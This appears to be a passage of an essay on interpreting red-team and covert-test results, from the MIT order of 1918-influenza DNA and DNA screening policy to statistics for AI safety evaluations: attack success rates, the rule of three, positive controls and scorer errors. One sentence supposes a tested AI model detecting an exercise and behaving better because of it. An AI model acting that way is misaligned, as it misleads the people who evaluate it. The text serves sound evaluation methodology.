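In October 2023, the MIT researchers Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. Esvelt told a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024) that the FBI had approved the exercise. All but two of the companies shipped, so at least ten of the twelve that belonged to the IGSC did.

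Esvelt gave the first public account in a May 2024 opinion article, *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*. He wrote that the material was surprisingly easy to get, even from companies that check orders for hazards. The full study appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2026.

Esvelt told the senators that everything the researchers and the companies did was legal. US law strictly controls the 1918 virus itself, but it did not prohibit selling the DNA his team ordered. The number of misses therefore depends on the rule used to define a miss.

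| What a company should have stopped | Misses among the 38 companies |
|---|---|
| Goods that are illegal to sell | 0 |
| Goods that its own screening protocol told it to stop | Unknown without the company's records |
| Any such DNA going to a buyer with no evident need for it | 36, if the researchers describe the buyer correctly |

All three rules are defensible. A prosecutor would use the legal one, an industry body would use its protocol, and someone worried about a pandemic would care most about who ends up with the DNA. Anyone judging the exercise has to know which rule the testers chose and whether they chose it before seeing the results, because testers who choose afterwards can report many failures or none from the same 38 orders.

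The official rules were also changing. The US health department issued its final revised guidance in October 2023, the month of the orders, and widened the range of DNA that companies should treat as a concern. A White House framework then changed the definition again. Epstein and colleagues report that the April 2024 draft covered any sequence found only in a controlled pathogen, while the final version, five months later, covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Shipping the same order could therefore count as a miss under the draft but not under the final version.

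### Four outcomes behind one count

A company that receives a suspicious order can respond in several ways, and the buyer sees only part of what happens.

| What happens at the company | What the buyer sees | Did detection fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices anything | The goods arrive | Yes |
| Staff notice, but ship because the goods are legal | The goods arrive | No, though the customer check or the rule may have |
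| Staff notice and query the order | A request for information | No, and the final outcome depends on what follows |
| Staff refuse the order | No goods | No, if screening was the reason |

Edison, Toner and Esvelt say that for most companies their design could not distinguish an order that nobody noticed from one that staff noticed but shipped because it was legal. Several IGSC members said they had noticed the orders.

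The two explanations call for different remedies. The company needs better software if its software failed to flag the DNA, but it needs a stricter rule or a better way to verify customers if the software flagged the DNA and staff shipped it anyway.

How much a shipment tells us about detection depends on how often companies ship after noticing. A company that doesn't notice will ship. If companies that notice still ship nine times in ten, because the goods are legal, a shipment is only about 1.1 times as probable from a company that didn't notice as from one that did, which is almost no evidence. If they ship only one time in ten, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a shipment is fairly good evidence that nobody noticed. We can't tell from the count of 36 which case is closer to the truth.

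Based on the shipments alone, anywhere from zero to 95 percent of the companies could have failed to notice. The IGSC members' statements would lower the upper limit. For example, if six companies noticed and still shipped, at most 30 of the 38 (79 percent) failed to notice.

A company that asks the customer one question and accepts any answer provides little protection, so testers should record the final outcome as well as the query. A refusal counts in the safeguard's favour only if screening caused it, since a company might also turn down an order because it can't make the product or doesn't take new customers.

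Whether a company reports a refused order also matters, because a buyer who is only refused can try another company. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, a set of EBRC recommendations to the US government, notes anecdotal evidence that companies differ widely in which orders they think they should report to the authorities. Two companies that refuse the same number of orders may therefore protect the public to different degrees.

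### The industry's reply

The IGSC replied to the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2024, calling it misleading. Epstein and colleagues summarise the reply as saying that the companies knew the orders were affiliated with prominent MIT laboratories, and that the IGSC's members had screened both the DNA and the customer correctly. On this view, a company did what it had promised if it recognised the DNA, saw a respected university behind the order and shipped legal goods.

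Esvelt described the buyer very differently to the Senate. He said the buyer gave a false name, had no connection with influenza research and pretended to be employed by an organisation that does no laboratory work. The address belonged to a nonprofit whose staff work at desks. A company checking its customers carefully should have asked why such an organisation needed DNA.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company might have seen the nonprofit's details and still connected the order with MIT in some other way, and different companies may have known different things. If most relied on an MIT connection, the test is weaker evidence about how they would treat a stranger without one.

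However, the IGSC's defence puts more responsibility on its members' customer checks, because a company whose software recognised the DNA then had to decide whether this buyer should have it. Since 2017 the IGSC's protocol had committed members to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to institutions "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". If that commitment covered these orders, a company needed to know who at MIT wanted the DNA and why, not just that MIT seemed to be involved.

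Two sets of records would settle most of the dispute. Each company's log from October 2023 should show whether its software flagged the order, which name and organisation the staff saw, what they checked and why they shipped. The log entries have to date from before the company learned of the test, because afterwards it had an obvious reason to claim that it noticed. The researchers' files should show what they submitted to each company and every message they received from it.

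The IGSC asks its members to keep screening records for eight years, so their logs from October 2023 should survive until late 2031. An independent reviewer could read these logs in confidence and publish only how many companies fell into each of the four outcomes.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. Esvelt helped found the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers screening software, and evidence that existing screening fails could help promote it. He has less to gain financially because the software is free, but he may still want companies to adopt it. The IGSC's members sell DNA and would suffer if customers or legislators thought their checks were useless. These interests are a good reason to distrust either side's explanation of the shipments until someone has seen the logs. They cast little doubt on the number of shipments, because the IGSC defended its members by saying they had screened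 correctly, and companies could easily have contradicted a false claim that they had shipped.

The two sides also agree on policy more than they appear to. Esvelt told the senators that the IGSC itself has asked Congress for regulation. He said that the companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

### What 36 shipments out of 38 support

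Even allowing for chance in a sample of 38, the count is strong evidence that the voluntary screening regime let this DNA through to this buyer. Whether the companies overlooked the DNA or recognised it and shipped it because they could, nothing in the regime reliably stopped the sale. At least ten of the twelve IGSC members shipped, so membership did not prevent it either.

The count does not show that screening software misses 95 percent of dangerous orders. Some of the 36 companies may have had software that worked and staff who overruled it, while others may have had no software. Epstein and colleagues cite interviews by Kane and Parker with 18 companies, whose screening methods varied in sensitivity and in how the companies monitored them. The average over 38 companies therefore combines very different safeguards and should not be blamed on any single product.

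The count also does not show that a buyer could complete a weapon. Esvelt told the Senate that the companies had shipped more than enough DNA to make the virus, and that many people could do the remaining work. He may be right, but the orders tested only whether someone could buy the material. Epstein and colleagues report that other specialists see buying DNA as one step in a complicated process, and the need for hands-on laboratory skill as a serious barrier for beginners. Settling that disagreement would require evidence about the later steps, which more orders would not provide.

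The share of companies that ship a covert order is also an imperfect measure of public safety. A malicious buyer needs only one seller, so if the buyer can find the careless companies, the public may not be much safer when 10 percent of companies ship than when 95 percent do. The share is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how many companies need to improve.

### Testing the software and testing the company

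A component test of DNA screening examines only the software. In proficiency testing, as Mackelprang calls it, an assessor gives a company a set of sequences, the company runs them through its system and returns the results, and the assessor grades them against a standard fixed in advance. The grade includes recall, the share of dangerous sequences that the software flags (one minus its miss rate). Everyone involved knows it is a test, which matters little for software that applies fixed rules. But the method cannot assess how staff follow up a flag or whether they report it, and it doesn't measure performance under real conditions.

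In an end-to-end test, which Mackelprang calls a stress test, a third party places orders through the company's ordinary channels. Each order then goes through the software, the customer check, any correspondence and the decision to ship. This method is the most realistic but the hardest to organise. Some orders could end in a report to the FBI, so the organisers need assurances that protect the participants and avoid wasting agents' time.

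A test of a company's screening software can't replace a test of its whole ordering process, or vice versa. Suppose the software flags 95 of every 100 dangerous orders, and staff deal properly with 80 percent of the flags. The company then stops only 76 of the 100 orders, even though its software scored well. Another company's software may score badly, but the company could still stop most strangers by refusing anyone without a verified laboratory.

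*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes a Microsoft-led component test, reported in 2025, in which some screening tools did not reliably detect certain AI-redesigned sequences. After developers updated the tools, mean detection of the variants judged most likely to work reached 97 percent. This does not mean that screening improved from the MIT figure of 5 percent to 97 percent, because the MIT figure is the share of companies that did not ship, while the 97 percent is the share of sequences that software flagged.

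Component tests also need a definition of failure. The workshop report *Testing Sequence Screening* found that the closest thing to a shared test was a pair of sequence sets that the IGSC used when admitting new members. Neither aimed to be comprehensive, and both were badly out of date. An IGSC working group then had four software developers screen the same sequences to build a prototype test set. The group's paper, *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, explains that accuracy is hard to assess partly because definitions of risk are ambiguous. If two developers disagree about whether a sequence is dangerous, they will also disagree about whether flagging it is a false alarm.

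Mackelprang's solution is to leave out the disputed cases and test only sequences that clearly meet the definition. This makes the test fair, and by June 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, had developed a test set with pass marks that industry generally supported. But a pass doesn't show how well a company handles the disputed cases, and the disagreement over the MIT orders was partly about what companies owed the public when the DNA ordered was legal.

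A third method is an audit. An auditor with access to a company's records can see why staff shipped a particular order, which neither a graded test nor a parcel can show. Mackelprang points out that audits depend entirely on how faithfully the company documents what it does, and that companies may be reluctant to open their files unless they are required to or given an incentive. The best evidence would come from a covert order followed by an audit of how the company handled it.

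### A stress test that varies customers and orders

EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a planned exercise that could distinguish between some of the explanations for the MIT result. A team would create customers with different attributes and orders with different levels of risk, and submit the orders through companies' usual channels in 2024 and 2025. EBRC would consult companies, law enforcement and security agencies on the framework beforehand, and brief them afterwards with an anonymised report.

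Varying the customer is the most useful feature of this plan. Suppose testers send the same order of concern to 80 similar companies, 40 of them chosen at random to receive it from a buyer at a known laboratory and the other 40 from a buyer without one. If 38 companies ship to the first buyer and only 6 to the second, customer checks make a large difference, and the IGSC's explanation of the MIT result becomes much more plausible. If 38 ship to the first and 37 to the second, the buyer's identity hardly matters, and the explanation fails.

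Companies might refuse a buyer without a laboratory whatever that buyer orders. Testers can check this by having both buyers order harmless DNA too. If companies sell harmless DNA to both but withhold the DNA of concern from the buyer without a laboratory, they are probably recognising what they have been asked to make. If a company ships the DNA of concern to both buyers, the testers can't tell without seeing the company's logs whether staff overlooked it or judged it legal to ship.

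EBRC also wanted to find sequences of significant concern that screening systems do not flag, and to measure how widely companies have adopted screening so that later tests could track progress. These aims can conflict, because testers have to repeat comparable orders each year to measure progress but are more likely to find unflagged sequences if they change the orders. EBRC would get clearer results by reporting the two sets of orders separately.

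Mackelprang wrote in June 2025 that the exercise was under way and that early results would be available soon. EBRC's page on the project still describes a plan and gives no results. The MIT test therefore remains the best-known end-to-end evidence, but it had a single buyer, and people still disagree about what the companies knew.

Sentinel Bio, the foundation that supports EBRC's exercise, wants 90 percent of companies to "correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-teaming scenarios" by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). As worded, a company that identified the DNA and still shipped it to a stranger would count toward that goal. If the aim is to keep such DNA from people with no legitimate need for it, the testers should also assess what the company does after identifying it.

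### US policy on testing

In October 2023, the same month as the MIT purchases, President Biden issued an executive order directing the Department of Homeland Security to develop a framework for evaluating and stress-testing DNA screening, with annual reports recommending improvements. The department had not produced the framework when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to Epstein and colleagues. EBRC's exercise was independent of that work and did not replace it.

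The 2024 White House framework relied mainly on companies' own declarations. It told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that declared they followed its screening rules, and no agency set up a formal way to check those declarations. In May 2025, another executive order withdrew the framework and called for a replacement by August.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training organisation, NIST will now set screening standards and verify that screeners, the systems that check orders, meet them. NIST will also red-team both screeners and suppliers, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NIST will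 also maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern.

Testing screeners and suppliers separately could prevent much of the confusion over the MIT result. If a supplier ships a test order that a verified screener flagged, the supplier is at fault. If the screener never flagged it, NIST can examine the screener. An official list would also settle for both sides whether the order should have raised concern. NIST would still have to state which responses count as a pass, because a flag, a query and a refusal are different results.

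The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. It will require people and organisations that receive federal life sciences money to buy from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that it doesn't require suppliers to screen private customers, and that a future administration could revise it. A company that sold only to private buyers could therefore skip screening without breaking the policy. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market, but both were still pending in mid-November 2026.

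## How many trials there were and what the count supports

The airport auditors reportedly got through in 67 of 70 tests, and 36 of 38 companies shipped the DNA that the MIT researchers ordered. Another 70 tests or another 38 orders would probably have produced slightly different counts. A confidence interval shows how much the counts could plausibly vary by chance, provided that the testers chose their targets and counted their trials properly.

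### Confidence intervals

Suppose a gate misses 40 percent of testers in the long run. If ten testers try it, exactly four will get in about a quarter of the time. Two or fewer will get in about one time in six, and six or more will get in about as often. Someone who sees four misses in ten therefore can't conclude that the true rate is 40 percent.

A 95 percent confidence interval contains the possible true miss rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For four misses in ten trials, the lower end is about 12 percent, the rate at which four or more misses would happen 2.5 percent of the time. The upper end is about 74 percent, the rate at which four or fewer misses would happen 2.5 percent of the time.

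The same method applies to the airport tests. If the true miss rate were 88 percent, testers would get through at least 67 times in 70 attempts about 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 99 percent, they would get through at most 67 times about as rarely.

| Result | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 40 percent | 12 to 74 percent |
| 40 of 100 | 40 percent | 30 to 50 percent |
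| 400 of 1,000 | 40 percent | 37 to 43 percent |
| 67 of 70 airport tests | 96 percent | 88 to 99 percent |
| 36 of 38 DNA companies | 95 percent | 82 to 99 percent |

Ten times as many trials make the interval only about a third as wide, so precision gets expensive quickly.

Statisticians call these intervals exact because they are calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. A common shortcut is to add and subtract about two standard errors from the observed rate. The standard error measures how much a rate typically varies from one sample to the next. The shortcut works well for 400 of 1,000, but for 67 of 70 it gives an upper limit above 100 percent.

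The "95 percent" describes the method. If many exercises used it, at least 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate, but nobody can tell which ones. The intervals in the table allow for error in both directions. A judge who only wants to know how high the rate could be can use a one-sided upper limit, which puts the whole 5 percent allowance for error on that side. The limits for the warehouse gate were one-sided.

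An interval describes a wider population only if the targets are a random sample of that population and the attempts are independent. Roth told Congress that the eight airports varied in size, but that doesn't mean they were chosen at random. So the interval of 88 to 99 percent is a good guide to what the same auditors would have found if they had repeated their tests at the same airports, but a weaker guide to the national rate.

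The DNA test had 38 companies but only one buyer. Its interval allows for chance differences between companies, but it can't show how they would treat a different buyer. If the 38 were most of the companies that could have filled the order, the interval would also be too wide as a description of that market, because the researchers would have left few untested.

### A random sample of tobacco shops

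The Synar programme, in which US states test whether shops sell tobacco to people under 21, is an example of how to estimate a rate for a whole population. According to the Nevada Division of Public and Behavioral Health, the state must inspect shops at random and without notice, and show that fewer than 20 percent of shops sell tobacco illegally. Otherwise it can lose part of a federal grant for preventing and treating substance abuse.

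Hawaii Department of Health's *Annual Synar Report* (2026) describes how the state hires the University of Hawaii to send underage inspectors to shops drawn at random from a list, in a survey kept separate from police stings. The sample can represent only the shops on the list, so the state also checks how complete the list is. In 2023 the list covered 97.1 percent of shops.

States also have to weight their results if they sample some areas more heavily than others. Suppose a state has 900 shops on one island and 100 on another, and inspects 50 on each. If 5 of the inspected shops on the large island and 15 on the small one sell illegally, the raw rate is 20 percent. Weighting each island's rate by its number of shops gives 12 percent.

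Vermont tried to inspect every shop. The Vermont Department of Health's *Annual Synar Report* counts 775 shops eligible for inspection in the year to September 2025, of which 65 (8.4 percent) sold tobacco to an underage buyer. Inspectors visited shops in random geographical order to make it harder for shops to warn their neighbours. Because the state did not use a sample, it reported a standard error of zero.

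That zero slightly understates the uncertainty. The report counts all 775 shops as inspected but also lists 46 eligible shops with incomplete inspections, mostly because they were closed when the inspector arrived. If nobody went back, the rate among all 775 could be from 8.4 to 14.3 percent. Chance also affects each visit, since a clerk who refused one buyer in October might have sold to another in May.

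Vermont now plans to switch to a random sample and should lose little useful precision by doing so. The federal form sets the upper limit at the estimated rate plus 1.645 standard errors. If the state had inspected a random 200 of the 775 shops and found the same 8.4 percent, the limit would have been about 11 percent, far below 20 percent.

States repeat these surveys every year, so the results can also show a trend. SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*, from the federal agency that runs the programme, gives a national violation rate of 40.1 percent in 1997, 8.5 percent in 2011 and 9.6 percent in 2018. The drop between 1997 and 2011 is far too large to be chance, but a modest change in how states ran their inspections could explain the small rise by 2018.

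A large count can't replace random selection. The West Virginia Bureau for Behavioral Health reports that undercover buyers obtained tobacco in 145 of 1,911 inspections (7.6 percent) done under a separate contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The state chose some of the shops because of complaints and others because they had just opened, so the confidence interval that random selection would justify, 6.4 to 8.9 percent, doesn't apply. If complaints tend to be accurate, 7.6 percent is too high for the state as a whole, and another thousand inspections chosen the same way would not correct it.

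### Undercover applications for health insurance

GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives the latest counts from covert tests of a different kind. To see whether the federal insurance marketplace would approve fictitious people for subsidised health insurance, GAO applied for four in October 2024, and all four received coverage for the rest of that year. It then sought coverage for 2025 for 20 fictitious people, and the marketplace approved 19. In September 2025, 18 were still covered, at a cost to the government of more than $10,000 a month.

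The 20 applicants for 2025 included the four from 2024, so these results cannot be combined as 23 approvals in 24 independent trials. The outcomes of the 20 applications can also be counted in several ways. One applicant went without coverage because an insurance broker stopped responding and GAO did not pursue the application. The marketplace later cancelled another applicant's coverage because GAO had not sent a requested document.

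| What the count measures | Count | 95 percent interval if the applications were a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Initial approvals among all applicants | 19 of 20 | 75 to 99.9 percent |
| Initial approvals, leaving out the abandoned application | 19 of 19 | 82 to 100 percent |
| Coverage still active in September 2025 | 18 of 20 | 68 to 99 percent |

GAO warns that the results are illustrative and "cannot be generalized to the overall enrollment population". Vermont can draw a sample from its list of tobacco shops, but nobody has a list of fraudulent insurance applications. GAO had to invent its own applications, and those from real fraudsters may be easier or harder to catch. Testers who make many attempts on a single safeguard, such as one AI model, face the same difficulty because they have to sample from attacks that may not have happened yet.

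Despite the warning, the count shows that the marketplace's checks were clearly weak against the kind of applicant GAO invented. If the marketplace normally approved only half of such applications, it would approve 19 or more in a set of 20 about twice in every 100,000 sets. GAO also got similar results when it tested the marketplace for 2014 to 2016, which makes an unlucky choice of applicants a less likely explanation. The count supports a demand to fix the checks, but Congress can't use it to estimate what share of fraudulent applications get through.

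### The rule of three

Even when every attempt fails, the true success rate may be above zero. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. When n is fairly large, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Failed attempts | Upper limit on the success rate | Rule of three |
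|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | Not usable |
| 5 | 45 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| 59 | 5.0 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 100 | 3.0 percent | 3 percent |
| 520 | 0.57 percent | 0.58 percent |

A red team that fails in all ten of its campaigns might still normally get past the safeguard about a quarter of the time. If it has run only one campaign and failed, its usual success rate could be close to 100%.

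Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests for testing AI models. A model that answers none of them harmfully could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57 percent, or one in 174, on requests of that kind. A model that produces harmful answers less often than that can easily pass by chance. With a true harm rate of 0.1 percent, it would produce no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts about 59 percent of the time.

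The table also shows how many attempts the warehouse's insurer should have asked for. To show at 95 percent confidence that a gate misses no more than 5 percent of opportunistic outsiders, the owner needs 59 attempts without a miss. But a gate that misses only 2 percent of outsiders would pass this test just 30 percent of the time. The owner could instead plan 124 attempts and allow up to two misses, which supports the same claim and which the 2 percent gate would pass about 55 percent of the time. The owner has to choose the plan in advance, because adding attempts until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

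### How strongly a null result favours the safeguard

An upper limit describes how often the testers might succeed. A judge usually wants to know something else, namely whether the safeguard is weak or sound. Kaur gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a weak safeguard, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a sound one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

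[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a team beats weak safeguards 90 percent of the time and sound ones 10 percent of the time. A failed campaign then has a probability of 0.1 if the safeguard is weak and 0.9 if it is sound, which is a likelihood ratio of nine in favour of the safeguard being sound. Someone who thought weak and sound equally likely before the campaign should now be 90 percent confident that the safeguard is sound.

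Suppose another team also beats weak safeguards 90 percent of the time, but beats sound ones 85 percent of the time. This team is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a sound safeguard as against a weak one (0.15/0.1), so after a failure the same judge should be only 60 percent confident that the safeguard is sound.

| Failed campaigns | Factor favouring a sound safeguard, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 | Factor favouring a sound safeguard, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85 |
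|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 81 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 729 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 7.6 |

Five failures by the second team are weaker evidence that a safeguard is sound than one failure by the first. Both teams could truthfully claim a 90 percent success rate against weak safeguards, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge how strong the evidence from their failures is. If a team beat weak and sound safeguards equally often, its failure would not be evidence that a safeguard is sound.

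A discriminating team can also replace a very large passive test, which uses a fixed list of prompts. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign by the first team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers, when the goal is to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent.

The largest numbers in the table deserve some suspicion, because small doubts about an exercise matter more as the calculated evidence gets stronger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone warned the defenders, and that no team would get past warned defenders. Three failures by the first team then favour the sound safeguard by a factor of about 67, down from 729. More failed campaigns would add little, because a leak would explain them too.

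The formula also compares only two possibilities, and both may be wrong. The chance of the second team failing five times in a row would be about one in 100,000 with a weak safeguard and one in 13,000 with a sound one. If that happened, the judge should suspect that the assumed success rates don't apply to this exercise.

### Positive controls

Testers can't measure q₁ on the safeguard in question, because the exercise is meant to determine whether that safeguard is weak. They have to measure it by running the same kind of campaign against a positive control. For an AI model, Kaur suggests using a reference model known to have the harmful capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

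The control needs enough trials too. If a team beats a weak target in 9 of 10 campaigns, the 95 percent interval for q₁ runs from about 56 to 99.7 percent. With q₁ at the observed 90 percent and q₀ at 10 percent, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a sound safeguard as against a weak one. With q₁ at the lower end of the interval, it is only about twice as likely.

The control's weakness must also resemble the one the judge fears. Almost anyone can walk through an unlocked gate, so success there is little evidence that a team would find a subtler fault. If possible, the testers should not know which target is the control, because they may try harder when they know there is a way through.

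In GAO's gun-buying tests, agents who disclosed a legal bar to the purchase got no guns in 72 attempts on ordinary websites, which puts an upper limit of about 4 percent on the success rate for attempts like theirs. Their two purchases on the dark web show that they could complete a sale and receive a gun. But they disclosed nothing there, so those purchases don't show whether their approach on the ordinary websites would have worked on a seller willing to break the law. A better control would have been a seller with a record of knowingly supplying barred buyers.

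A null result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests if the AI model under test detects the exercise and behaves better because of it, while the control does not. The control then makes the testers look more effective than they are against the real target.

Estimating q₀ is even harder because the testers need a target they know to be sound. Kaur falls back on the highest plausible value of q₀, which gives the lowest plausible strength for the null result.

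### A hundred tries in one campaign

Counting each of an adaptive tester's tries as a separate trial, instead of counting the whole campaign as one, can make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. Suppose half of all teams would think of an approach that beats a weak safeguard. A team that doesn't think of it may fail a hundred times in a row. Treating those failures as 100 independent trials would give an upper limit of 3 percent on the success rate, even though half of all teams would get through. Treating them as one failed campaign gives an upper limit of 95 percent, which is a much weaker claim but a correct one.

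A second campaign counts as a new trial only if it starts afresh. Kaur requires a different operator or a new random starting point, and no information carried over from the first campaign. The defenders should not have learned from the first campaign. Ten teams that read the same manual may all fail for the same reason, and their ten campaigns would then provide less evidence than ten independent trials.

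A less extreme version of this problem, called clustering, arises when trials come in groups whose members tend to give similar results. The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If ρ is 0, trials in the same group are no more alike than any others, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, every trial in a group gives the same result, and the design effect is m. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. A hundred tries with a correlation of 1 therefore count as one trial.

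Test prompts often come in families written from the same template. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 153, so the upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and prefers a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

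Even a tiny correlation between results from the same inspector matters when each inspector visits many shops. Vermont used 15 inspectors for its 775 shops, or about 52 shops each. If some inspectors look older than others, clerks will be more likely to sell to them. With a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is about 2, so the inspections provide only as much information about how shops treat underage buyers in general as roughly 390 independent visits would. States already allow for clustering among shops in Synar surveys by calculating how many shops a simple random sample would need and multiplying by the design effect.

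Even after this correction, the airport result shows that checkpoints missed the great majority of attempts. If the 70 tests were spread evenly over Roth's eight airports, with a within-airport correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 1.8. The lower limit on the miss rate would fall from 88 percent to about 84 or 85 percent.

A judge also has to check that the numerator and the denominator count the same thing. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and for four of them a scorer judged an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had collected five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the rate per answer better reflects what users see. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, there could have been anywhere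 from 4 to 20 harmful answers, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of the total.

### Whether a clean sheet can outweigh a failure

Kaur argues that many clean results can matter more than one failure of the safeguard, though red-teamers often assume that no number of them can. In a test of 520 prompts, Kaur compares a model with a 1 percent harm rate to one with half that rate. Measured on a logarithmic scale, a test with no harmful answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer.

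The calculation is correct but easy to misread. At these rates, even a single harmful answer favours the safer model, so having none strengthens that conclusion rather than outweighing a sign of danger.

The table repeats the comparison for other pairs of harm rates. Each factor shows how much more probable the result is under the hypothesis it favours.

| Harm rate if weak, and if sound | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
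|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, 0.5 percent | Favours sound by 14 | Favours sound by 6.8 |
| 0.2 percent, 0.1 percent | Favours sound by 1.7 | Favours weak by 1.2 |
| 0.1 percent, 0.05 percent | Favours sound by 1.3 | Favours weak by 1.5 |
| 0.5 percent, 0.005 percent | Favours sound by 13 | Favours weak by 7.6 |
| 0.1 percent, 0.001 percent | Favours sound by 1.7 | Favours weak by 60 |

If the sound model's harm rate is half the weak model's, the strength of the evidence depends on the weak model's rate. When that rate is below about 0.13 percent, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence of danger than a run with no harmful answers is of safety. Between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent, the run with no harmful answers is the stronger evidence, although a single harmful answer is still a sign of danger. Above about 0.27 percent, a single harmful answer is no longer a sign of danger.

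The choice of hypotheses matters as much as the result. A run with no harmful answers gives almost the same evidence in the first and fourth rows, but a single harmful answer favours the sound model in one row and the weak model in the other. Kaur compares a rate with half that rate because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent improvement. With that choice, a single harmful answer can favour the weak model by at most a factor of two. If the sound model's harm rate is a hundredth of the weak model's, the maximum is a factor of 100. If "sound" means that the harm can't happen, one genuine failure proves that the model isn't sound.

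Kaur's result is therefore useful to someone deciding whether an update has halved a fairly common problem, but it doesn't reassure someone who fears a rare catastrophe and for whom a tolerable failure rate may be thousands of times lower than the one they fear. Lower rates also require many more clean results. Suppose one model has half the harm rate of another. Testers need 458 clean results to favour the safer model by a factor of ten if the higher rate is 1 percent, but more than 46,000 if it is 0.01 percent.

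### Comparing success rates from different exercises

The airport and DNA tests gave almost the same rate, but this does not show that the two safeguards are equally good, because the rates measure different things. The airport rate is the share of tests in which someone got a banned item through a checkpoint, while the DNA rate is the share of companies that shipped goods they could legally sell. The comparison therefore lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence.

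Two rates may not be comparable even when they have the same name. Hawaii raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2016, according to the Hawaii Department of Health. A shop that sold to a 19-year-old was obeying the law before the change and breaking it afterwards, so violation rates from the two periods measure different things. West Virginia's violation rate of 7.6 percent doesn't show that its shops are more careful than Vermont's, with 8.4 percent, because West Virginia chose which shops to inspect partly on the basis of complaints, while Vermont tried to inspect every shop.

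The number of tries often causes problems in AI red teaming, because the usual "attack success rate" is the share of goals the attacker achieves, however many tries each one takes. To test how much this matters, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to an older Meta model up to 50 times each, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods had scored 88 percent on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone probably explains much of that method's score.

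A poorly chosen list of requests can also make a success rate invalid. The researchers examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the same earlier study. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the AI company's policy, but seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. If a model answered all ten, the attack's success rate would be 100 percent, even though most of the answers would arguably be harmless.

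The choice of scorer can reverse which model looks safer. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a scorer that followed fixed rules counted attacks as successful on 24 percent of goals against Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT did the scoring, the rates were 64 and 36 percent.

If testers know how often a scorer makes each kind of error, they can correct the rate. Let t be the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The true rate is then

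(observed rate − f) / (t − f)

For example, if the observed rate is 60 percent, t is 90 percent and f is 30 percent, the true rate is 50 percent. The testers must measure t and f separately for each system and each method of attack, ideally by having people check a random sample of the scorer's decisions. Errors in those estimates add to the uncertainty of the final rate.

Even a fair comparison may need far more trials than either exercise had. Testers need about 80 independent attempts on each safeguard to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 40 percent miss rate and a 20 percent one. Kaur calculates that they need about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with the same reliability. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, they would detect that improvement less than a quarter of the time.

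## From test results to real-world risk through base rates

Every attempt in a red-team exercise is hostile, because the testers make all of them. In ordinary operation, almost every passenger, order or request is harmless. A miss rate alone is therefore not enough for a guard to judge how seriously to take an alarm, or for the public to judge how much danger it faces. Both judgments also depend on the base rate, which is the share of passengers, orders or requests that are hostile in ordinary operation.

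### What a flag means when threats are rare

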